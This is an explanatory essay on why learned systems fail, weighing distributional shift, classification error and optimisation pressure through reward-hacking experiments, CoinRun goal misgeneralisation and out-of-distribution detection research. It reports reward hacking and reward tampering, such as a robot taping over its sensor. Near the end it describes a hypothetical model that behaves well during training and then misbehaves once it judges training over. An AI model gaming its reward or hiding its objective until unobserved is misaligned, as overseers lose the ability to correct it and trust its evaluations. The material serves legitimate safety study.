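# Distributional shift, classification error and optimisation pressure as causes of failure in learned systems

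## What the three explanations of failure are

A learned system is a computer program, such as a spam filter, translation program or chatbot, that gets its behaviour from examples or trial and error rather than from rules a person wrote. When such a system fails, researchers tend to give one of three explanations. Distributional shift means that the inputs differ from the ones the system learned from. Classification error means that the system gets familiar inputs wrong, as any imperfect system sometimes will. The third explanation is that a search has found and exploited the system's mistakes. The search may be done by a person trying to fool the system, or by a training process that favours whatever earns a high score. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the process favours high scores.

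A single failure can involve all three causes. Much of the disagreement in the literature is about which one is to blame, and the answer matters in practice because the remedies differ.

### Examples, graders and policies

Suppose engineers want a program that recognises photographs of cats. They collect photographs, ask people to label each one "cat" or "not cat", and adjust the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. The labelled photographs are the training examples. The finished program is a classifier, a model that assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes.

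The training photographs came from particular websites, cameras and countries. The training distribution is the probability distribution that describes this source. A tabby on a sofa has a fairly high probability under it, and a thermal image of a lynx has almost none. Engineers usually hold back some of the labelled photographs from training, run the classifier on them and calculate the fraction it gets wrong. This fraction estimates the rate of classification error on the training distribution, but the estimate may not hold for photographs from any other source.

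Many learned systems do more than sort things. A chatbot writes answers, and a game-playing program chooses moves. The rule such a system uses to pick its outputs or actions is called its policy, and it is usually a trained model itself. In reinforcement learning, each attempt is scored with a number called a reward, and training changes the policy slightly so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but an essay comes with no score, and having people judge millions of attempts one by one is too expensive. Engineers therefore use a grader, which scores outputs or accepts and rejects them. Some graders are fixed tests, such as a set of checks that a piece of code has to pass. Others are learned models. A learned grader is called a reward model when its scores are used to train another system or select its outputs.

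*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to train a text generator with a learned reward. People annotate a collection of outputs, engineers train a reward function on the annotations, and reinforcement learning then trains the generator to score well on that function. Each update changes the generator, which changes the mix of texts that the reward function has to score. A reward function that is accurate on held-out annotations can therefore still score texts wrongly during the generator's training.

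Designers want outputs with high true value, but they optimise a proxy score that only approximates it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r\*(x, y) for the true value of an output y given a prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy score. They call the difference, r\* − r̃, the proxy gap. They say reward hacking happens when optimisation systematically moves probability towards outputs that maximise r̃ while r\* falls.

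### One grader in four situations

In an invented example, a school system wants to mark short science answers automatically. Teachers mark several thousand pupils' answers, all in English, as pass or fail, and engineers train a grader to reproduce the marks. They test it on 1,000 answers held back from training, half good and half bad. The grader gets 20 wrong, failing 10 good answers and passing 10 bad ones. The 10 bad answers it passes are false passes, meaning bad outputs that a grader accepts.

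In ordinary use, the grader marks answers written in English by next year's pupils at the same schools. About 2 per cent of the marks will be wrong. These errors need no special theory, because the engineers had already measured the grader's error rate.

A school in Lisbon then adopts the grader, and its pupils answer in Portuguese. The training examples contained no Portuguese, so this is a clear case of distributional shift. The grader may do tolerably well, or it may pass every answer that contains a number, and the 2 per cent figure does not help predict which.

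A textbook publisher uses the same grader differently. A language model writes 100 answers to each question, and the publisher keeps the one the grader scores highest, a procedure called best-of-n (here n is 100). Graders of this kind can rank answers because they usually compute a probability of passing. Nobody is trying to fool the grader, but the procedure favours answers the grader overrates as well as answers that are good. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* reports that reward models with similar performance on familiar data can give very different rewards to a policy's outputs. Two graders that each got 20 of the 1,000 test answers wrong might therefore pick quite different answers for the publisher.

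The last pupil has not done the reading but has found a way to query the grader from home. She submits a guess, then adds technical vocabulary and reorders sentences until a version passes. She is an adversary, an agent that seeks inputs on which a system errs, and the answer that passes is an adversarial example.

Failures in ordinary use and on the Portuguese answers are easy to diagnose, but a false pass for the publisher or the cheating pupil is harder. The grader may have had the weakness all along and would have passed the same words from an honest pupil. Perhaps no honest pupil writes like that, so the answer is far from anything the grader learned from. And perhaps nobody would have found the answer without 100 drafts or an evening of attempts. All three explanations can be true of the same answer. The engineers need to know which contributed most to the failure to decide whether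 to get more answers marked, get different kinds of answers marked, or limit how hard people and programs can search for answers the grader will pass.

### Where the question comes from

By 2019, people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend, often compared adversarial examples with Goodhart's law. This law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates it with a cleaning robot. Ordinarily, the robot's success might rise in proportion to the bleach it uses, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

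In *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, John Maxwell (2019) thought the comparison between adversaries and optimisers was overrated, because an adversary picks inputs because a model errs on them and an optimiser does not. The only common factor he granted was classification error, since any model still handles some inputs badly. He added in brackets that maybe adversaries and optimisation both tend to push inputs off the part of the distribution where a model performs well, in which case the common factor would be distributional shift.

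Maxwell ran no experiment and did not propose a way to tell the two candidates apart. He did repeat an argument from Justin Gilmer and colleagues that a model with any classification error is in theory open to attack. The significance of this argument depends on what counts as an adversarial example. A commenter objected that a close-up of the sun which a cat detector labels "cat" should not count, because it looks nothing like any image an attacker would start from. Maxwell replied that it does count, because he defines an adversarial example as any input that someone can deliberately use to make a classifier misclassify. Under that definition, the link between error and attack is true almost by definition, since every error that someone can find on purpose is already an adversarial example. If an adversarial example must instead be a small change to a natural input, the link is an empirical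 claim that could turn out false.

The game in Maxwell's title is a proposed contest, and its design separates the candidate causes more carefully than his remark does. Each contestant submits a program, which receives some labelled data from an unknown function and has to guess the input at which the function is highest. The function represents what a human operator wants. The score is regret, which is the function's true maximum minus its value at the program's guess. Most inputs have negative values, and the program may abstain for a score of zero, so the contest rewards caution. The organisers can make the task harder in two separate ways. They can corrupt the labels with noise, even assigning some at random, or they can restrict the program to a region of inputs with little or no labelled data, which is how Maxwell adds distributional shift. The program searches for a maximum in both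 versions, but corrupted labels produce errors on familiar inputs, while the restricted region produces errors on unfamiliar ones.

Before Maxwell, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed Goodhart's law, distributional shift and reward hacking among the names different writers had given to similar failures of optimised systems. Treating the terms as rough synonyms ignores the question of whether one of them explains another.

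Some later work explicitly treats one explanation as a case of another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents reward hacking as a form of distributional shift. People compare responses drawn from one distribution, and the optimised policy produces responses from a new one. The text calls the difference in how well the reward model predicts preferences on the two distributions the "reward-model generalization gap". A forum post, *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, describes the same mechanism. With enough data, a reward model's training error comes arbitrarily close to its average error on the whole training distribution. But a low average error guarantees accuracy only where that distribution has good coverage, and optimising a policy against the model moves the policy's outputs elsewhere. This explanation is coherent, and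 it fits the publisher's 100 drafts if the winning draft is strange. It fits less well if the winner is an ordinary-looking answer of the sort the grader wrongly passes 2 per cent of the time.

### How published classifications divide failures

Researchers have published many classifications of how learned systems fail. Most include categories for distributional shift and reward hacking. They usually omit ordinary classification error or list it as a cause of another failure.

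Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designers may have specified the wrong objective, which leads to harmful side effects and reward hacking. They may have the right objective but find it impractical to evaluate often, so the system extrapolates badly from a few samples. Or the objective may be right and the learning may go wrong, and the paper lists unsafe exploration and distributional shift under this group. Ordinary error has no heading of its own and appears only in the description of this last group, which mentions poorly curated training data and models that are not expressive enough. The paper also contains an early version of the comparison that Maxwell disliked. It describes a learner as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function" and counts adversarial inputs to a learned reward function as one form of reward hacking.

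In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report they replaced a year later, Everitt and Hutter (2018) look for sources of misalignment in the loop that connects an agent, its surroundings and its reward. They draw the loop as a causal graph and ask whether each function in it could be specified wrongly by the designers, misled by something, or altered by the agent's own actions. In one of their hypothetical cases, a factory robot sticks up coloured tape that makes its reward function register the task as done. This case crosses the usual boundary between optimiser and adversary, because the robot optimises only for reward and produces an adversarial example in doing so.

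They also give misalignment a formula. Write u for the designers' utility and ũ for the utility that the agent maximises, both put on a common scale. Misalignment is then E|u − ũ|, the average size of the disagreement, and it follows that

E[u] ≥ E[ũ] − E|u − ũ|.

An agent's true value is at least its own score minus its misalignment, E|u − ũ|, where the averages are taken over the histories that the agent's own policy produces. A flaw in the reward function therefore does no harm if the policy never leads to the situations it affects, but does great harm if the policy favours them. Engineers measure error rates on held-out examples, which follow a different distribution, so those rates cannot stand in for E|u − ũ| unless the policy's behaviour resembles the examples.

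In a recent survey, Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the policy exploits. The lowest level is surface features that go along with high scores, such as length or a deferential tone. The next levels, in ascending order, are shortcuts in reasoning that the grader cannot distinguish from honest work, the grader's own biases, and the tools, tests and logs around it. They attribute reward hacking to three forces, which are the compression of complex human aims into a simple score, the search pressure of training, and the way policies and graders adapt to each other. Ordinary error gets no category here either, although compression comes close to supplying one. A compressed score can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark, and a grader with that defect would make the mistake on familiar inputs too. But the survey uses shift to explain how Goodhart's law operates, because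 strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the grader's training data represented weakly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses a simpler division, between flawed reward signals, which are repaired by revising the reward, and environments with bugs or missing constraints, which have to be fixed themselves. The paper concedes that the boundary is fuzzy, since reward and environment together define the task.

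Other classifications sort failures by intent. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, separates eleven kinds of failure that an attacker causes from six that nobody intends. The six include reward hacking and distributional shift as separate entries. Another of the six, "natural adversarial examples", is the closest to ordinary error. It covers inputs that no attacker has altered but that the system gets wrong, which researchers find by searching for hard cases. Sorting by intent is useful to a security team, which has to know whether an attacker is at work, but less useful for diagnosing the grader. If an honest pupil and a cheating pupil submit the same bad answer and both pass, the grader has the same defect in both cases, yet the catalogue classes one failure as unintended and the other as an attack.

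*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, also classifies risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Its four areas are misuse by a user, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks that arise among many parties. A mistake is a harm that the system causes unknowingly, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. This category would include both the grader's errors on English answers and its failures on Portuguese ones, so it does not separate classification error from distributional shift. Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and leave gaps. They put mistakes outside the paper's scope because they expect testing and other standard engineering practice to keep severe harm from mistakes unlikely.

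Daniel Dewey's *My understanding of the alignment problem* reduces the field to two problems. Evaluation breakdown occurs when a model's behaviour becomes too sophisticated for its graders, human or automatic, to understand, so the model can earn a good evaluation by hiding bad outcomes. High-level distribution shift occurs when the basic workings of a domain stay the same but the broader situation changes. The model remains competent but does something its designers never wanted, such as committing fraud once it can get away with it. In the comments, Dewey gives a test to distinguish the two. If a model misbehaves in the world, either it behaved that way in training and nobody noticed, or training never included a similar enough situation. One commenter replied that almost any catastrophe would then count as a shift. The test also makes evaluation breakdown broader than Dewey's definition.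 If the grader passed some bad answers during training and the engineers overlooked them, the failure counts as evaluation breakdown under the test, even though the model's behaviour was not sophisticated. Dewey is concerned with systematic harm and does not claim to cover every failure.

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey, places most failures under reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. For instance, an agent in the game CoinRun runs to the end of the level and ignores a coin that the testers have moved. According to the survey, the two kinds of failure can be hard to separate. When a chatbot trained to be harmless gives a detailed harmful answer, the failure looks like goal misgeneralisation if the answer would have earned a low reward, but like reward hacking if the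 people who labelled the training data tended to reward helpfulness above all. The diagnosis therefore depends on how the labellers would have judged the answer, which cannot be determined from the output alone.

The remaining schemes are specific to reward models. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) lists three broad types of failure: model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralisation. Ambiguous preferences can lead to wrong scores on familiar outputs, but such scores are not a separate type in this scheme.

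Pang and colleagues come closest to treating ordinary error as a separate cause. They distinguish three reasons a reward function can give high scores to bad text. Annotators may systematically mislabel a group of examples. The labels may be right, but an irrelevant feature may happen to correlate with quality in the data. Or the data may leave out certain kinds of text, which they call covariate shift. They illustrate this last cause with an earlier negotiation program that drifted into incomprehensible sentences, which its reward function had never learned to score. Only this last cause requires a distributional shift, since the first two can produce errors on the training distribution itself.

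Their Sudoku experiments show what such errors can lead to. The task was to complete a partly filled grid, so a simple check could verify each answer. For the mislabelling case, they built a million training examples, half labelled valid and half invalid, but included 500 invalid grids among those labelled valid. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other example did. The resulting grader was right on 99.3 per cent of held-back examples, but it also passed all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tested. They then used it to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The average reward climbed above 0.8 out of 1, the share of outputs ending in 7 settled at around 85 per cent, and the share of valid grids never reached 15 per cent. A model trained to imitate the examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7 per cent right.

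In a second experiment all the labels were correct, but in 99.9 per cent of the invalid grids some number repeated among the last nine. The grader scored 99.9 per cent on held-back examples. Early in training, most of the policy's outputs avoided such repeats and earned high rewards, but 92.8 per cent of those outputs were wrong.

Distributional shift still occurs in these experiments. The grader learned its mistake from the mislabelled training set, in which 0.05 per cent of grids ended in 7. Reinforcement learning then raised that share to about 85 per cent of the grids the policy produced, an increase of roughly 1,700 times.

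## What counts as a shift away from the training distribution

Whether the Sudoku policy left the training distribution depends on the definition. Some training grids also ended in 7, so the policy did not leave in the sense of producing grids that the training source could never have produced. But it produced some grids much more often than the source did, which is a very large shift if the definition is based on frequency. Published work uses both definitions and several others, often without specifying which.

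### Kinds of shift

Write x for an input, y for its correct label, and P(x, y) for the probability of meeting the two together. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe a shift in labelled data as a change in P(x, y) between training and test. This joint probability splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

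The vertical bar means "given", so P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right label for a given x. Each standard kind of shift changes one factor.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, while the right label for each input stays the same. The Portuguese answers from the Lisbon school are an example, as long as Lisbon's teachers use the same standard for a pass.

Concept shift changes P(y | x). If an exam board stops accepting Pluto as a planet, an answer that lists nine planets passes one year and fails the next. The pupils may write the same answers as before, in which case nobody could detect the shift from the answers alone.

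Label shift changes P(y), the proportions of good and bad answers, but not what good answers or bad answers look like. In the original test the grader passed 490 good answers and 10 bad ones, so 2 per cent of its passes were false. If it moves to a school where 90 per cent of answers are bad, it still gets 2 per cent of answers wrong, but out of every 1,000 it now passes 98 good ones and 18 bad ones, so more than 15 per cent of its passes are false.

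An input can be new without a distributional shift. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation program that learns from United Nations documents and then translates new ones. The new documents come from the same source as the training documents, so translating them is ordinary generalisation within the distribution.

A system can also cause the shift itself, which Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. Their main example is a news recommender that engineers judge by how well it predicts users' clicks. Its score can rise because it predicts better or because its users become easier to predict. Inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate readers away, which is a covariate shift. Exposure to a false story can make the same reader more inclined to believe it, which is a concept shift.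 By contrast, when a crash-prediction program trained on summer data is used in snow, the shift has an external cause. Some self-induced shift is welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the collisions it predicts.

Krueger and colleagues built a small prediction task to find out when training leads learners to use this route. The program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods did not exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners then often made the worse prediction of more than 0.5, because it lowered their later error. The measure of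 performance was the same in both cases, so the shift came from how the researchers arranged the optimisation. Rotating learners between copies of the task removed the effect here, but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

### Support and density ratio

Let p be the distribution of inputs in training and q the distribution of inputs in use. The support of p is the set of inputs to which p gives non-zero probability. The density ratio of an input is

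w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

or how many times more probable the input is in use than in training. (For continuous quantities such as the brightness of a pixel, p and q are densities, meaning probability per unit of volume.)

These two ideas determine how much a test on held-back data can guarantee. Let e(x) be the probability that a system errs on input x. If the correct labels have not changed and every input met in use lies within the support of p, then

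error rate in use = average of w(x) · e(x) over the training distribution.

If the density ratio never exceeds some number W, the error rate in use is at most W times the error rate on the training distribution. A grader with 2 per cent error and a maximum ratio of 5 will be wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. The Sudoku grader had 0.7 per cent error, but with a ratio of 1,700 the limit is above 100 per cent and rules nothing out. For inputs outside the support of the training distribution, the ratio is infinite and the calculation gives no limit. The system may still do well on those inputs, but the held-back test cannot show that it does.

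### Four meanings of "off the distribution"

When people call an input "off the distribution" or "out of distribution", they may mean that it lies outside the support, that it lies inside the support but has low density, that it has a high density ratio, or only that a detector (a program that scores how unfamiliar an input seems) has flagged it. These four meanings do not pick out even roughly the same inputs.

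If a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time is flipped 1,000 times, the most probable single sequence is all heads. Its probability is 0.6 to the power 1,000, or about 10⁻²²², which is some 10⁷⁰ times the probability of any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails. Yet in practice it never occurs, because it is only one sequence, while about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ sequences have exactly 600 heads. About 99.9 per cent of the time, the number of heads falls between 550 and 650.

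A sequence of all heads lies inside the original coin's support, and no sequence is more probable under that coin. Its density ratio depends on which other coin might have produced it. If the alternative is a two-headed coin, the ratio of the sequence's probability under that coin to its probability under the original is about 10²²², which is overwhelming evidence of a switch. If the alternative is a fair coin, the ratio is about 10⁻⁷⁹, which favours the original coin. A detector that counts heads will flag the sequence, but one that flags only improbable sequences will accept it.

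A density model is a program that learns to estimate p(x) from examples. An old safety proposal was to train one alongside a classifier and refuse any input to which it gave low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the model gave the house numbers a log density about 3,300 bits higher per image on average, although they were unlike anything in its training set.

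The same thing happened with two other types of density model and with other pairs of image collections. For example, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher density to handwritten digits. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not give higher density to the animals and vehicles.

A year later, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed an explanation similar to the coin example. In a bell-shaped distribution over images, centred on a plain grey image, plain grey has the highest density, but there is so little volume near it that samples almost never fall there. They fall in a thin shell around it, at a distance of about σ√d, where d is the number of dimensions and σ is the spread in each. For 3,072 dimensions, that distance is about 55σ, and the samples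 look like noise. The clothing model behaved similarly. It gave an all-black image the highest density of any image the researchers tried, but nobody observed it generating one.

They therefore proposed testing whether an input's density is typical of the distribution, and flagging densities that are too high as well as too low. In the coin example, the surprise of a sequence, measured as minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, is about 971 bits for a typical sequence and 737 bits for all heads, so the test would flag all heads as too probable. With images, the method caught several of the cases that plain density had missed. But how well it worked varied greatly between density models, and they note that earlier researchers had considered typicality and decided it was not a crucial factor.

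Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the principled test is a ratio of likelihoods, not a density. The coin example supports them, but it also shows a drawback. A ratio needs a second distribution, and someone facing a single strange input may have no idea where it came from.

Many detectors use the classifier itself instead of estimating densities. They flag inputs on which it is uncertain or whose internal features lie far from those of the training examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that uncertainty about a label is not the same as unfamiliarity. The conference version of their paper, *Position*, points out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently put an aeroplane in one of the two classes if the aeroplane has features that distinguish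 cats from dogs. A recent introduction to the field, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), defines anything not inside the "in-distribution set" as out of distribution, including breeds of dog missing from the training photographs. It adds that inputs far from the training set are very easy to detect. But Nalisnick's density models ranked house numbers as more familiar than frogs and lorries, even though house numbers look very different from both to a person.

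A shift could also be defined geometrically. A common intuition is that models interpolate between their training examples and fail when they have to extrapolate. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as an input falling inside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and extrapolation as an input falling outside it. The paper cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d examples, and outside it if there are fewer. At 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion examples.

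Much the same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected a few of an image classifier's internal features and measured the share of test images from ImageNet, a large image collection, that fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90 per cent with 10 features, 26 per cent with 20, and 1 per cent with 30. Test images are no more likely to fall inside the hull if the data lie on a thin curved surface (the data manifold), because the likelihood depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the surface.

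These were ordinary test images from the same collection as the training images, and image classifiers do well on such images. If being outside the hull counted as a shift, nearly every successful prediction in computer vision would be a prediction under shift. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes part of this result in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer to the few dimensions it uses, and found that most test images lay inside the hull in that smaller space. But he too concludes that the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion. A hull depends on which examples engineers happened to collect, whereas support and density ratio depend on the source the examples came from.

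### A shift that breaks the goal and leaves the skill intact

The survey by Ji and colleagues illustrated goal misgeneralisation with the CoinRun agent from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin against a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place.

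The agents still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so nothing favoured one over the other. To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers built levels with an end wall it could pass through. It reached such a wall 114 times and each time continued right, through the wall, so it was not heading for the wall either.

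Goal misgeneralisation differs from a loss of skill, and Langosco and colleagues give a formal test to tell them apart. The test compares two explanations of the path a policy follows in the new environment, that the policy is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. The policy has misgeneralised its goal if its true reward is low and the goal-directed explanation makes its paths more probable. They checked the test on paths they constructed in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it walked efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when it got lost. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the diagnosis in CoinRun relies on watching what the agent does.

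How often the agent gets the coin is a poor guide to whether it is pursuing the coin, because it often runs into the coin on its way through the level. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that their agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A program that picks at random among moving right, jumping right and dropping right collected it in 55.50 per cent. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They then gave a different agent unlabelled images from the test environment, from which it derived two candidate rewards, and had a person choose the right one. After further training on that reward, it reached 71.70 per cent. The first agent's failure was largely due to missing information about which of two goals was meant.

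CoinRun is also useful for comparing the meanings of "off the distribution", because the researchers controlled the training distribution exactly. A level with the coin in the middle had probability zero in training, so it lay outside the support. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2 per cent of levels. This put such levels inside the support, with a density ratio of 50, and the agents went for the coin far more often. But an agent can also succeed outside the support. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to find coins anywhere, including the middle, which was still outside the support. The slightly wider range of positions was evidently enough to separate the coin from the wall.

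*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a CoinRun agent that handed control to an expert agent whenever a detector flagged the situation as unfamiliar. The paper tested five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action, and an anomaly detector that examined either the screen or the agent's internal representation of it. Every method worked better than no help, but the agent tended to ask for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than all five uncertainty measures and about as well as the anomaly detector.

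The information was available on the screen. When Trinh and colleagues trained a helper directly on the test levels, using the raw image, it called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A similar helper that saw only the agent's internal representation did not respond to the coin's position. The researchers suggest that this representation does not include the coin because the agent never needed it in training. The levels were outside the support and the agent failed on them, but nothing inside the agent reflected the change. The reverse case is a sequence of coin flips that all land heads, which lies inside the support but is immediately flagged by a simple head count.

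### Dewey and Ngo on whether shift explains anything

In CoinRun, the agent already tended to go right before anyone moved the coin. One could say that the shift caused the failure, or that training caused it earlier and the shift exposed it. Daniel Dewey and the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued about this in the comments under Dewey's account of the alignment problem.

Ngo described a model that grows more intelligent during training until it realises that it could turn on its operators. The danger arises even though the environment stays the same. Dewey answered that a more capable model will find new harmful behaviours in some set of situations. Either its trainers see those behaviours and fail to recognise the harm, or they never put the model in those situations and it encounters them later. He thought it sloppy for trainers to rely on an earlier version's good behaviour, because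 a later version may behave differently.

Ngo's other case was humanity. The skills and goals that make humans dangerous to other species developed in the environment where humans evolved, and humans then used them to change that environment. The shift was therefore a result of the problem rather than its cause. Dewey thought this case supported his view, because someone training humans to be harmless to other species would have seen little harm in the ancestral environment and a great deal in the new one. In his view, such a trainer should have checked for harmlessness under a wider range of circumstances, or kept humans somewhere the circumstances could not change.

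Ngo also argued that everything in the real world shifts all the time, so the concept does not narrow anything down. When Dewey restated his test, Ngo objected that it makes almost any catastrophe a shift by definition. The agent caused no catastrophe in training, so if it causes one afterwards, it must have met a situation that training lacked, whatever the reason for its behaviour. Ngo did not deny that shifts occur before catastrophes, but he thought they were an uninteresting description of what is going on. He offered an analogy that he admitted was unfair. Humans now live in different places from the ones they evolved in, and most of their dangerous behaviour happens in those places, but "locational shift" explains little about why humans are dangerous, because the danger comes from their cognition.

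Dewey and Ngo were partly asking different questions. Ngo wanted to know what produces the behaviour, while Dewey wanted to know what trainers could have done. "You never tested it in a situation like this" is a useful answer to Dewey's question even when the ultimate cause lies inside the model.

Whether every catastrophe is a shift by definition depends on whether shift is defined relative to the training set or the training distribution. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million, and its engineers train and test it on 100,000. They will probably see no failures. If the deployed model then receives a billion inputs from the same distribution, it will fail about 1,000 times, even though the distribution has not changed. These failures would count as shift under Dewey's wording, that training never included a similar enough situation, but not under a definition based on the distribution.

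Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had already described a hypothetical case that favours Ngo's side. In it, a trained model is itself an optimiser, searching for outputs that serve its own objective. If that objective differs from the one its trainers intended, and the model understands that training would correct it, it may behave well until it judges that training is over. From outside, good behaviour in training followed by bad behaviour in use would look just like a failure to cope with new inputs. Hubinger and colleagues trace the problem to the failure to give the model the right objective, and write that "the underlying problem is not the distributional shift itself".

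They doubt that engineers could prevent every detectable shift. A system that is never allowed to encounter anything new cannot solve new problems, and some differences between training and use are very hard to remove. In use, the model may run for longer, accumulate more memories, detect that it is no longer being updated, or come across the factors of a number too large for anyone to have factored during training. They add that if such a model could not tell training from use, its best strategy might be to misbehave at random with some fixed probability, and that failure would not involve a shift.

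The CoinRun agent partly resembles a model that behaves well in training because it expects to be corrected otherwise. In both, the shift exposes a fault that training left in place. But the CoinRun agent has no strategy for hiding its fault, and a wider range of coin positions in training was enough to remove it. Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to think that a wider range of training tasks might not help with the other model, because it could behave perfectly on them without its objective changing.

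### What has to be fixed in advance

Ngo is right to object when someone picks a definition of shift after the failure, because something always distinguishes the moment of failure from everything in training, even if it is only the date. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal make a related criticism of the standard definition, under which any difference in distribution counts. They warn that researchers may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases, and they provide a template for stating which shifts a piece of work covers.

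A diagnosis of shift is testable only if it specifies which two distributions it compares and on which variables. A change in a coin's position on the screen is enormous when measured by the coin's location but slight when measured by the colour of every pixel. The diagnosis also needs a measure, such as support or density ratio, with a threshold chosen beforehand. Engineers can estimate a density ratio by training a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from inputs met in use. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, an input to which it assigns a 90 per cent probability of coming from use has an estimated ratio of 9.

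The definition of failure has to be separate from the definition of shift. If every failure counted as evidence of shift, we could never identify a failure that happened without it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for this separation for runtime monitors, which are programs that try to discard a system's unsafe predictions before they do harm. They want engineers to judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions, not by whether it flags inputs unlike the training data.

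The engineers responsible for the school grader could test whether distributional shift explains its mistakes. They would choose variables such as language, length and vocabulary, estimate the density ratio of each answer pupils submit, and have teachers re-mark a sample without seeing the ratios. If the grader's mistakes are concentrated among answers with high ratios, shift on those variables is a good candidate for the cause. If the grader is wrong just as often on answers with ratios near 1, the engineers need another explanation.

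## Classification error on familiar inputs

If the school grader is wrong as often on ordinary answers as on unusual ones, its mistakes are probably classification errors. Engineers measure the rate of such errors before release, but the rate omits a lot of information, including which inputs the system gets wrong.

### Error rates and error sets

A system's error rate is the average, over the training distribution, of e(x), the probability that it errs on input x. Its error set is the set of inputs on which it errs. A test on held-out examples estimates the error rate but reveals only a few members of the error set.

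Two models can have the same error rate but misclassify different inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. The 50 models classified 75.9 per cent of test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. But two of them gave different labels to an average of 16 per cent of the images.

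An input can also be in the error set but barely affect the error rate. If the grader passes every answer that mentions phlogiston, but only one pupil in a million mentions it, this defect adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate, though someone who searches for errors may still find it.

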